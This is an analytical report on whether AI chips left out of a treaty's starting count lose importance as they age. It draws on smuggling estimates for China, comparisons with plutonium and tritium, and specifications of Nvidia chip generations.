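# Do Hidden AI Chips Lose Their Importance? Ageing Accelerators and Errors in a Treaty's Starting Count

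## The starting count of chips, and why a missing chip differs from missing plutonium

For several years researchers, and lately some governments, have discussed international agreements that would limit the development of artificial intelligence, much as treaties limit nuclear weapons. Some proposals would require tests before a powerful model is released, and others would stop the largest training runs for years. Most would have inspectors count and monitor the specialised computer chips on which large AI models depend. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, explains that because chips are physical objects, states can check controls on them far more easily than controls on data or algorithms. Chip production is also concentrated in a few companies, with Taiwan's TSMC making about nine tenths of the most advanced logic chips. The United Nations'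 *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that such concentration would let a verification system work with the consent of relatively few players.

The chips in this report are accelerators, processors built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as Nvidia's A100 and its successor, the H100. The size of a training run is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it uses. Because accelerators differ in speed, analysts convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's 8-bit rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. The conversion ignores memory and the links between chips.

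Developers use this computing power for pretraining, fine-tuning and inference. Pretraining is the large first training run that produces a general model, and it has usually taken thousands of accelerators working together for weeks or months. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a much smaller scale. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trial and reward. Inference is running a trained model to answer questions or do other work.

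### The baseline and its gaps

An agreement that counts chips needs a baseline, the count that states have declared and inspectors have checked when the agreement starts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes initially locating the chips through states' own reports and physical inspections, then monitoring them with cameras or devices on the chips.

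Later checks depend on that list. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that accelerators store occasional traces of the models they train and that inspectors examine a random sample of each owner's chips. A single trace from a forbidden run would expose the owner. But inspectors can sample only the chips they know about, so the paper also calls for a directory of chip owners and assurance that no secret stockpiles exist outside it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) likewise requires states to account for the use of known data centres and to verify that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

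Chips that leave the factory after the agreement starts are easier to track. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think that inspectors could follow each new chip from the production line to its data centre, because so few plants can make one, and could halt production if tracking failed. If that works, states need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement starts, and any chips they miss then will stay hidden. The baseline error is the difference between the number of chips declared and the number that exist at that date. The undeclared chips are the hidden stock, while the declared stock also includes chips made later.

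Most chips would be easy to count. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect a "census" based on chipmakers' records to reach very high coverage, because a few multinational companies own the vast majority of the chips and keep them in a limited number of large data centres. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty. In its commentary on the draft, If Anyone Builds It's *Article V Chip Consolidation*, MIRI supposes that intelligence agencies probably already know where the large data centres are.

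The rest of the count is harder, and deceit is only part of the reason. Koopmanschap and Barten start from a public count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Records link 15.7 million of these to an owning company. Of the other 4.5 million, the count lists 1.12 million under China and 3.36 million under a mixture of smaller known firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think more research could trace many of these, leaving on the order of a million chips, or about 5% of the total, unaccounted for. That figure is a rough upper limit on a hidden stock rather than an estimate of one, since an untraced chip may be in an ordinary university cluster.

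A state that wanted to hide chips could press companies under its jurisdiction to falsify records, as Aarne and Petrie point out. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how a state could also hide them physically. It could divert chips in transit, claim to have melted down chips it had kept, leave extra chips in plain sight among the declared servers, or put them in a room missing from the building's plans. He proposes a countermeasure for each method, mostly borrowed from nuclear inspection.

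Chips missed in the starting count are easier to find when many are in one place. A site with 10,000 H100e draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks too large for its building, so satellites can usually detect it. At 1,000 H100e, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket. A hundred H100e fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten give these figures for sites that nobody is trying to hide. With deliberate concealment, they say, inspectors could not fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

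### The argument that the error fades

Some argue that an error of tens of thousands of chips in the starting count would matter less each year, because the hidden chips wear out and newer ones outperform them. Undeclared plutonium, by contrast, stays dangerous for thousands of years.

MIRI's commentary on the draft treaty, published on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book by two of the institute's leaders, treats AI chips as short-lived. The treaty presumes approval for sales of chips between member states, but not for sales of chip-making equipment. The commentary explains that equipment can produce new chips for many years, while the life of an AI chip is "typically only a few years", so selling chips has a relatively short-term effect. This explanation is about legal sales, not hidden chips. Baker similarly suggests that states could store chips for a set period before destroying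 them, so that any chip a cheat diverted at that point would already be unusable or obsolete.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) presents the conclusion about hidden stocks as an objection to its own plan, namely that tracking down existing chips isn't worth the trouble because the flow of new ones will soon overwhelm them. Scher and colleagues reply that risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as their share of the total. The premise and the rebuttal therefore both come from people associated with the same draft treaty. They don't contradict each other, but seeing why requires distinguishing the meanings of "obsolescence".

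### Breaking, outclassing and outnumbering

Hidden chips break as memory develops faults, connections crack and power supplies fail. A project that cannot get repairs from the manufacturer has to strip some machines for parts to fix others. Breakage reduces the number of operations that the stock can perform.

The release of a newer chip makes an older one less attractive to companies, but no slower. The H100 performs about three times as many 8-bit operations per second as the A100 and draws less than twice the power, so a company with limited electricity and floor space earns more from the H100. A chip lifetime of "a few years" mostly describes how long the chip stays commercially attractive, and even for companies it may be too short. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) reported an analyst's view that older chips stay in good use and do not lose value very fast. A covert project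 cannot openly buy the newer chip, so its only alternative to the old chip is no chip.

New production outnumbers hidden chips. Each year's output adds to the declared stock, so the hidden stock becomes a smaller fraction of the world's computing power, even though its own computing power does not fall.

Only breakage lowers what the hidden stock can compute. Outclassing and outnumbering raise what everybody else can compute. A simple formula keeps them apart:

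hidden share = (hidden stock × fraction still working) / declared stock

Both stocks are measured in H100 equivalents (H100e). Breakage lowers the numerator of the fraction. New chips raise the denominator through both their number and their speed, since a faster chip counts as more H100e.

In the table below, the baseline is 10 million declared H100e with another 100,000 hidden, an error of 1%, and 1% of the hidden chips fail each year. The table shows the hidden share over four years, both if the declared stock doubles every year and if its owners keep it constant by replacing failed chips.

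| Years after the start | Hidden H100e still working | Hidden share, declared stock doubling yearly | Hidden share, declared stock constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 1 | 99,000 | 0.50% | 0.99% |
| 2 | 98,010 | 0.25% | 0.98% |
| 3 | 97,030 | 0.12% | 0.97% |
| 4 | 96,060 | 0.06% | 0.96% |

If the declared stock doubles every year, the hidden chips' share falls about seventeenfold. Growth of the declared stock accounts for a factor of 16 and breakage for a factor of 1.04. If the declared stock stays the same size, the share barely changes. If nobody replaces the declared chips that break, and both stocks fail at the same rate, the share does not change.

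The 1% failure rate is an illustrative assumption, and heavily used chips may fail much faster, but the result is not very sensitive to it. At 10% a year, about two thirds of the hidden chips would still work after four years, and the share in the constant case would be 0.66%. The growth rate matters more. The world's AI computing power has lately grown at least as fast as the doubling in the example, but an agreement may well be intended to stop that growth, which would remove the main reason to expect the error to fade.

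### A share of the total, or a fixed amount

Even where the hidden chips' share of the world's computing power collapses, that share is a good measure of danger only if the danger comes from competition. A government that hides chips to overtake its rivals, in military AI for example, gains little from 0.06% of the world's computing power when its rivals have the rest. Aarne and Petrie develop this reasoning furthest. They grant that better algorithms let a small stock do more, but argue that the same algorithms usually help the owners of large stocks too, so those owners are very likely to stay ahead. They can then use their stronger systems to build defences against whatever the weaker ones make possible. On this view, an agreement would need to govern only the moving frontier and could leave aside "static limits on capabilities".

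That holds if the declared projects keep advancing and if defence is possible. Scher and colleagues expect some technologies to favour the attacker so heavily that defence is infeasible, and offer biological weapons as a possible example. If a model above a certain level of ability is dangerous in itself, the danger depends on whether the hidden stock can produce or run that model, regardless of the size of everyone else's stock.

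Shavit calculated how many H100s a developer would need to finish training runs of various sizes within a year, assuming that the chips work at full speed throughout. A run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, his projection for a model with a trillion parameters, would take about 4,030 of them. The 100,000 hidden H100e in the example could finish that run in 14.7 days when the agreement starts. Four years later, after some have broken, they would need 15.3 days, although their share of the world's computing power would have fallen from 1% to 0.06%.

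Real runs are slower because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. Even so, the 96,060 chips left after four years could exceed all the limits that Koopmanschap and Barten collected from existing proposals, which ban training above thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. At full speed, these chips could perform about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, so a third of that speed would be enough to pass even the highest threshold.

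Total training computation is speed multiplied by time, so a smaller stock of chips can also do the same training by running longer. In principle, a thousand H100s could finish in four years what four thousand finish in one. A run cannot be extended indefinitely, because the machines have to keep working and the model may be out of date before it is done, but there is no sharp minimum size below which a stock is harmless.

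The computing power needed for a given ability is fixed only for a given method. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which algorithmic progress cuts the FLOP needed by a factor of three each year. Four years at that pace would divide the requirement by 81, so Shavit's run, which took 4,030 H100s for a year, would take about 50. The hidden stock would then have become far more useful for reaching that ability, even though some of its chips had died. This extrapolation favours the cheat, because it assumes that progress continues under the agreement and that the covert project learns of it or makes it alone. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research to prevent that progress. Still, the calculation shows that hidden chips can become more important with age.

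Shavit noted in 2023 that as chips get faster and algorithms improve, inspectors must examine more and more chips to enforce a rule about a fixed level of ability. He also noted that the most concerning training runs may be those near the frontier, which should stay detectable with few samples. Which effect matters more depends on a judgement about where the danger lies, which counting chips cannot settle.

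### Plutonium, uranium and tritium

Nuclear inspection is the usual comparison because it also begins with a declaration. Under the non-proliferation treaties, states report the amount and location of all the nuclear material in their territory, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the accounts. Baker found the record encouraging for declared sites and less so for secret ones. The older inspection system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. In each case, other states discovered the weapons programme, or the government running it abandoned it, before it had produced a bomb.

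Bomb material that a state leaves out of such a declaration hardly decays. The two main bomb materials are plutonium-239, with a half-life of about 24,100 years, and uranium-235, with a half-life of about 704 million years. In a century, plutonium-239 loses roughly 0.3% of its atoms, and uranium-235 loses about one atom in ten million.

Age could still spoil a weapon in other ways. When a plutonium atom decays, it emits a helium nucleus and recoils through the metal, so helium and damage to the crystal structure build up over decades. The United States has thousands of pits, the plutonium cores of its warheads, that date from before 1990, and its weapons laboratories studied whether they would keep working. To speed up the ageing, scientists mixed in a small amount of plutonium-238, which decays far faster. JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, reviewed the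 results in 2006 and concluded that, as far as the ageing of plutonium is concerned, most types of pit have credible minimum lifetimes of more than a hundred years. In 2012 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory reported no unexpected problems in samples with an equivalent age of about 150 years, though JASON warned in 2019 that the research had not had enough priority since then. All these studies applied a strict standard, that an old warhead must perform as its designers intended, whereas a state with a hidden lump of ageing plutonium can melt it and cast it again.

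The IAEA's unit of concern is the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and both figures include an allowance for losses in manufacture. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. The amount depends on the physics of sustaining a chain reaction, so it stays the same however many warheads other countries have. A rival's arsenal may change how much a single bomb is worth in a crisis, but not the bomb's ability to destroy a city.

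Small errors in nuclear accounts are therefore serious and stay so. In 1996 the US Department of Energy published its plutonium accounts for the previous half-century and found a gap of 2.8 tonnes between the books and the measured stock, about 2.5% of all the plutonium the country had acquired. The department attributed the gap mostly to measurement error, overestimates of early production and material stuck in equipment. If it were a hidden stock, it would amount to 350 significant quantities, and other states could not count on it shrinking over time. North Korea's first declaration to the IAEA, in 1992, reported a single separation of about 90 grams of plutonium, but the inspectors' samples pointed to several separations. The dispute was over perhaps one or two bombs' worth of plutonium, and it led North Korea to announce in 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

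Plutonium is measured by its mass, which hardly changes with time. A hidden stock of chips can quickly become a smaller share of the total, but the amount needed for a given ability can also shrink, so the stock does not simply lose importance with age. The critical mass of a given lump of plutonium does not shrink in this way. Inspectors have a practical advantage with chips, because whoever hides them must risk discovery to use them. Plutonium can lie in a vault for thirty years and lose almost nothing, but an idle accelerator produces no computation, and a busy one needs electricity and gives off heat.

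Tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons, decays much faster than plutonium. It has a half-life of 12.3 years, so a stock loses about 5.5% a year. Most modern warheads contain a few grams, which fuse as the plutonium core explodes and release neutrons that make far more of the core undergo fission. Without a reactor to replenish it, a hidden reserve of tritium would fall to a quarter of its size after 25 years, regardless of what other states produced in the meantime. A hidden stock of chips that failed at a steady 5.5% a year would shrink at the same rate, but at the example's 1% a year it would take 69 years to lose half. States with arsenals have had to plan around tritium's decay. The United States stopped producing tritium in 1988 and for years relied on what it recovered from retired warheads, before it began making more in a civilian power reactor in 2003. A simple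 fission bomb of the Nagasaki type needs no tritium, so losing a tritium reserve weakens an arsenal without disarming it.

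## Smuggled Nvidia chips in China: the size and age of a real unrecorded stock

No state has yet declared its chips under an AI agreement, so nobody has measured the error in a starting count. The closest real case is the stock of Nvidia accelerators that reached China in breach of American export rules. The United States banned sales of its best AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it extended the ban to the slightly restricted versions that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, and in April 2025 it required a licence even for the H20, a much weaker model. Chinese companies kept buying banned chips through intermediaries.

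Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Washington think tank CNAS, describe a case that journalists uncovered. A company in eastern China wanted about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million. A broker in Malaysia helped it set up a shell company there, with a website and an email address, and rented space in a Malaysian data centre to hold the chips in case Nvidia's staff inspected them. Some weeks later the chips went on to China, so an inspector's count in Malaysia would soon have been out of date.

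The Chinese government may be able to find these chips even though they are missing from American records. Selling them is legal inside China, and Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that some of the newest have turned up with a state-owned carrier. An honest Chinese declaration could therefore include them. The smuggling estimates indicate how badly outsiders might misjudge such a declaration, but they are weak evidence of how many chips China would choose to leave out.

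### Counting from cases, vendors and supply chains

Documents alone account for only a few hundred chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that traces illicit trade through public records, found 56 restricted chips in Chinese universities' purchases over about six months, and 50 shipments worth $13.4 million in trade data for 2023 to 2025. C4ADS thinks these findings almost certainly understate the trade. Every larger estimate relies on allegations, extrapolation or both.

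Grunewald and Fist estimated how many chips were smuggled into China in 2024 by modelling two routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers and ship them on. In the other, smugglers use real cloud companies abroad as fronts, buy directly from server makers and forward some of the chips. For each route, the model multiplies quantities such as the number of vendors and the chips each sells in a year, repeatedly drawing each input at random from a plausible range (a Monte Carlo simulation). The median was about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. As a separate check, they searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips. Multiplying these by the average stock that sellers mentioned gave about 100,000 H100s, though some listings were probably fake and the biggest deals would never appear on such sites.

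In October 2023 the same two authors estimated a 50% chance that more than 12,500 chips would reach China in 2024 if smugglers made a concerted effort. Their later median estimate is eleven times that number. Between the two estimates, reporters found brokers who handled thousands of chips at a time.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers 2024 and 2025 together. It starts from a list of alleged diversions totalling about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, by the end of 2025. Two cases account for nearly 90% of that computing power. In the larger case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, but the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China. The other case involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia audited the company in late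 2025 and could not find about 50,000 of them.

Megaspeed denies smuggling, and the chips reported missing may be accounted for. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, without saying how many were there. If that is right, the alleged total falls to about 171,000 H100e. Grunewald also cites a newer report that a network moved about 240,000 banned chips through Chinese companies. This could raise the total, but it is not publicly known how far the two cases overlap.

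Epoch AI estimates the total by discounting alleged cases that may be false or may have failed, then scaling up for undetected smuggling. The weakest part of the estimate is the detection rate, for which Epoch AI uses a median of 25% and a range of 10% to 80%, guided partly by studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. If genuine known cases involved 100,000 chips, the total would be 125,000 at a detection rate of 80% but a million at 10%. The resulting median estimate is about 530,000 H100e.

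A second calculation multiplies the number of vendors in China's grey market, between 38 and 150 for 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, between about 200 and 12,000. Its median is about 700,000 H100e. Averaging the two sets of simulations gives Epoch AI's headline figure of 660,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This range is narrower than that of either calculation, and probably too narrow, because the two calculations share several of the same reported cases.

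*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates 452,000 H100e (194,000 to 1.3 million) over the same period. It combines Grunewald and Fist's figure for 2024 with a similar simulation for 2025. The median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro charges became public. Epoch AI's vendor calculation also draws on Grunewald and Fist, so the rough agreement among the three estimates is weaker confirmation than it looks.

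SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, instead uses a model that tracks chips from the factories to their destinations. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, report that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. The firm regularly finds more chips leaving the producing countries than data centres outside China report installing. This gap includes smuggled chips that no court or journalist has noticed, but it can also include chips in warehouses or in undisclosed data centres elsewhere. The public article gives neither a range nor a breakdown by year.

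Trade statistics support the claim that the flow is large, although Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket". China records where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they send them, so their records disagree when goods pass through a third country. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compares the $3.8 billion of servers that China recorded as imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025 with the $0.6 billion that Malaysia recorded as exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, $3 billion would buy about 170,000 H100e, and that is through Malaysia alone. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, find at least $11 billion for 2026 in similar data. Their data include ordinary servers, which don't need to be smuggled, but the average price of $350,000 to $450,000 per machine points to AI servers.

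### Shares of China's and the world's computing power

The estimates are hard to compare because they use different units and dates. Grunewald and Fist count chips that arrived in 2024, Epoch AI counts H100e up to the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis gives electrical power as of November 2026.

How many chips 1.5 gigawatts would supply depends on whether SemiAnalysis's figure covers whole servers or only the chips. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* assumes one kilowatt per chip, which gives the number in its title. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) lists the maximum power of whole servers, which is 10.2 kilowatts for an eight-chip H200 server and 14.3 for a B200 server, from the newer Blackwell generation. If SemiAnalysis means whole servers, 1.5 gigawatts would supply between 840,000 B200s (1.9 million H100e) and 1.2 million H200s (1.2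 million H100e), since a B200 is more than twice as fast as an H200. If it means the chips alone, the total would be considerably higher.

The table compares the estimates as of the end of 2025. To estimate total computing power in China, it adds each smuggling estimate to ChinaTalk's counts of legal imports (460,000 H100e) and Chinese chips (904,000 H100e). The world total of 20 million H100e is Epoch AI's figure, as cited by ChinaTalk. The SemiAnalysis row is a rough calculation. It starts from the whole-server reading and subtracts about 600,000 H100e for arrivals in 2026, which is what $11 billion would buy at the prices in the Supermicro case.

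| Estimate | Smuggled H100e by the end of 2025 | Share of computing power in China | Share of the world's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist, 2024 arrivals only, converted by Epoch AI | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 7% (1–31%) | 0.5% (0.1–3%) |
| Epoch AI, public allegations | 282,000 | 17% | 1.4% |
| ChinaTalk | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 25% (12–49%) | 2.3% (1–7%) |
| Epoch AI, modelled total | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) | 33% (18–54%) | 3.3% (1.5–8%) |
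| Patel and colleagues, backdated | 0.6–1.3 million | 30–50% | 3–7% |

A baseline that missed every smuggled chip would be wrong by a few per cent worldwide, somewhat more than the 1% error in the earlier worked example, but it could be wrong by a third for China.

All these figures leave out chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia. American rules generally allow this. ChinaTalk puts the rented chips at about a million H100e, though the estimate could be off by several hundred thousand either way. Grunewald judged in November 2026 that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. The country hosting the rented chips could declare them, so they would not be hidden from a treaty's baseline, but a count by location would not show who was using them.

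### Huawei's output and the claim of 5%

Besides smuggling, China's total is uncertain because outsiders disagree about how many accelerators Chinese companies make legally, above all Huawei, whose Ascend series dominates. SemiAnalysis's and Bloomberg's estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ by 50%. SemiAnalysis put shipments that year at 805,000 Ascend chips, including 653,000 of the more advanced 910C. Epoch AI cited a reported company target of 400,000 for that year, and American officials expected no more than about 200,000.

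Definitions may explain part of this spread. The older 910B contains one silicon die, and the 910C contains two of the same dies. Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in violation of export controls, so it could ship many more chips than Chinese factories could supply. Grunewald and Fist calculated that two to three million such dies would yield 750,000 to 1.125 million 910Cs if a quarter failed in packaging. An analyst who counted only Chinese factory output would miss most of those chips.

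At ChinaTalk's conversion rates, the difference between 200,000 chips and SemiAnalysis's 805,000 is roughly 400,000 H100e. The uncertainty about one company's output in one year is therefore almost as large as ChinaTalk's median estimate of all the chips smuggled in over two years.

Some people who discuss a possible deal between the United States and China are nevertheless optimistic about counting chips. They think intelligence agencies could probably estimate a rival's stock to within 5%, because governments will not start hiding chips in earnest until late, and ordinary business records will exist until then. Sceptics point to the gap over Huawei and doubt that agencies will do much better than independent researchers in the next few years. They add that China might reasonably distrust American chipmakers' production records.

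The optimistic view is strongest for the world total, which chipmakers' records largely cover. It is much weaker for smuggled chips, which smugglers already hide by using shell companies and have labelled as tea or toys. A margin of five per cent either way on the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk locates in China gives a range about 180,000 wide, while Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips alone is 1.3 million wide.

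Government agencies can draw on intercepted messages and confidential customs files that outside analysts never see. But in 2025 Grunewald and Fist were still urging the American government to make such collection a top intelligence priority, and the bureau that enforces the export rules had six officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. Public estimates sometimes agree. ChinaTalk's estimate from chip supply and a colleague's separate estimate from the needs of Chinese models both came to about 2.8 million H100e, including rented chips, but the newsletter claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude. A 5% error is possible if both governments open their records, but no published estimate so far is close to that accurate.

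### A stock that stays young

The generations in the unrecorded stock matter as much as its size, because the argument that hidden chips lose importance depends on their already ageing. In 2023 reporters mostly found A100s, a 2020 model, being sold by the dozen. In 2024 the trade was mainly in H100s and H200s. Epoch AI estimates that these made up about 83% of that year's smuggled chips, compared with the 67% that Grunewald and Fist assumed, with A100s as the rest. For 2025 it estimates a roughly even split between the H100/H200 generation and Blackwell, which Nvidia launched only in December 2024.

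Applying those proportions to Epoch AI's median estimates of 169,000 chips in 2024 and 280,000 in 2025 gives about 280,000 H100s and H200s, 140,000 Blackwells and 29,000 A100s. A Blackwell does around two and a half times the work of an H100, so the Blackwells would supply more than half of the stock's computing power and the A100s barely 1%. More than half of that power at the end of 2025 therefore came from chips about a year old or less.

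Buyers of smuggled chips have good reason to prefer the newest models. Grunewald and Fist estimated in mid-2025 that the best banned chip was about seven times as fast for training as the best one China could legally import. Smuggling a new chip also carries much the same risk as smuggling an older one. A state hiding chips from treaty inspectors would have a further reason, since electricity use and cooling can reveal a site. By IFP's figures, a B200 server performs 2.25 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H200 server on 1.4 times the power, so a building with the same power supply would hold about 1.6 times the computing power.

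The hidden chips would therefore be close to the best available at the date of the agreement, and would become outdated only later. IFP finds that recent generations have trained frontier models for roughly four years on average, though it expects that period to shorten now that Nvidia releases a new generation about once a year. If the past pattern held, Blackwells hidden at the end of 2026 would stay fit for frontier training until about the end of 2028. They would remain useful for other work well after that. Companies still rent the A100 in 2026, although newer chips have outperformed it since 2022.

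Physical wear is harder to judge. ChinaTalk's total does not subtract chips that have burnt out, and Nvidia does not service smuggled clusters. It is unclear whether Chinese engineers can repair them without Nvidia, so some of the chips in the table may no longer work.

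## Nvidia's A100: outperformed since 2022, still rented in 2026

Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020 and surpassed it with the H100 in 2022. Blackwell followed at the end of 2024, and Rubin, the newest Nvidia accelerator on sale, in the second half of 2026. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reported that Rubin brought in $20 billion in its debut quarter. Someone who hid A100s in 2020 would have seen three better generations arrive in six years. The A100's history helps show how much the arrival of better chips matters by itself.

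### Four generations compared

The table below gives speeds for both 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, because 16-bit numbers are more precise but a chip can process more 8-bit numbers per second. A chip's memory holds the model, and memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chip reads data from that memory. Link speed is the rate at which it exchanges data with neighbouring chips.

| | A100 (2020) | H100 (2022) | Blackwell Ultra (2025) | Rubin (2026) |
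|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations, trillions per second | 312 | 990 | 2,500 | 4,000 |
| 8-bit operations, trillions per second | 624 | 1,979 | 5,000 | 17,500 |
| Memory, gigabytes | 80 | 80 | 278 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 2.0 | 3.35 | 8.0 | 19.2 |
| Link speed, terabytes per second | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Maximum power of the chip, watts | 400 | 700 | 1,400 | 2,300 |
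| 16-bit operations per second per watt, trillions | 0.78 | 1.41 | 1.79 | 1.74 |
| 8-bit operations per second per watt, trillions | 1.56 | 2.83 | 3.57 | 7.61 |
| Memory bandwidth per watt, gigabytes per second | 5.1 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 8.3 |

The A100 figures are Nvidia's own. The H100 speeds are half those Nvidia advertises, because the advertised speeds assume a technique for skipping zeros that programmers hardly ever used. Most of the figures for Blackwell Ultra, the improved version of Blackwell, come from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) gives two standard power settings for Rubin, 2,300 watts for the highest speed and 1,800 watts for the best efficiency. The table uses the higher one, which slightly understates how efficient Rubin can be.

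A Rubin chip performs about 13 times as many 16-bit operations per second as an A100 but draws almost six times the power, so it performs only 2.2 times as many per watt. In 8-bit arithmetic the gain per watt is about fivefold. The gap can be even wider for training, because the A100's 8-bit mode handles only whole numbers, which suit running a model much better than training one. A developer who trains in 8 bits on Rubin and in 16 bits on the A100 gets nearly ten times as many operations per watt from the newer chip.

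At 16 bits, Rubin at full power does no more computation per watt than Blackwell Ultra. Chu and colleagues explain that Nvidia doubled the width of the circuits for 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic and left the 16-bit ones as they were, expecting most work to move to shorter number formats. How far an old chip falls behind therefore depends partly on whether developers can switch to those formats. IFP found in December 2025 that developers still trained most models in 16-bit formats, and that nobody was known to have trained a flagship model in 4 bits.

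### Memory, bandwidth and links

The number of chips a large model needs depends on how much memory each chip has. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) uses the example of Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers set during training. Stored at a little over 4 bits each, the parameters take up about 1,490 gigabytes, which fits on six Rubin chips or 19 A100s. Three ordinary eight-chip A100 servers would therefore be enough, with about 430 gigabytes left over for users' requests. The model would need just as many H100s, because the H100 has no more memory than the A100.

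Memory bandwidth usually limits inference. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters and a stored record of the text so far from memory. It performs few operations on each byte it reads, so its arithmetic circuits are idle much of the time. When the chip reads in a long prompt, it can process many tokens at once, and arithmetic becomes the limit. The A100 computes at about a third of the H100's speed but reads its memory at about three fifths of the H100's rate, and it reads slightly faster per watt of chip power. The A100 is therefore less far behind in inference than its arithmetic speed suggests. Rubin is further ahead, with more than nine times the A100's bandwidth.

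Pretraining depends on arithmetic and on the links between chips, because the chips must repeatedly combine their results. The A100's link is a fifth as fast as Rubin's, but industry experts told IFP that most pretraining does not need the large groups of tightly linked chips that Nvidia now sells. They said developers can arrange the work to avoid bottlenecks, except perhaps on clusters of well over 100,000 chips.

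The tightly linked groups help most when users want fast replies from very large "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Nvidia's tests suggest that H200s, which it links in groups of eight, become about 3.5 times less efficient when 64 of them share such a job. Owners can sometimes make the groups larger, as Google did in 2020 when it joined two A100 servers into a single group of 16 chips.

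### Four times the electricity after five years

An owner can make up for slower chips by using more of them, but this takes more electricity. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a study with Epoch AI, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) measured how fast this disadvantage grows. They collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers that started work between 2019 and early 2025 and fitted trends to the 57 that were among the world's ten fastest when they began operating. For each, they divided peak 16-bit speed by the power requirement of the whole data centre, including cooling. This measure of efficiency improved by a factor of 1.34 a year (90% confidence interval 1.25 to 1.43). Nearly all of the gain came from new chips, because the buildings were already close to maximum efficiency.

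Each year's new machines therefore needed about 25% less energy than the previous year's for the same work. The gap compounds:

electricity needed by old chips / electricity needed by new chips = 1.34^(years between them)

Two-year-old chips need 1.8 times the electricity that new chips would need for the same work, and five-year-old chips need 4.3 times (confidence interval 3.1 to 6.0). Chips do not use more electricity as they age, however, so a hidden site does not need a larger power supply over time.

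In the table above, 16-bit efficiency follows the trend almost exactly from the A100 to the H100, growing by a factor of 1.8 in two years, but then falls below the trend. In the four years from the H100 to Rubin, 16-bit efficiency grew by a factor of only 1.2 and 8-bit efficiency by 2.7, while the trend would give 3.2. These figures are for chips alone, and the study's data end before Blackwell was in wide use. Still, "four times in five years" may overstate how far a stock of H100s falls behind, especially if competitors keep training in 16 bits.

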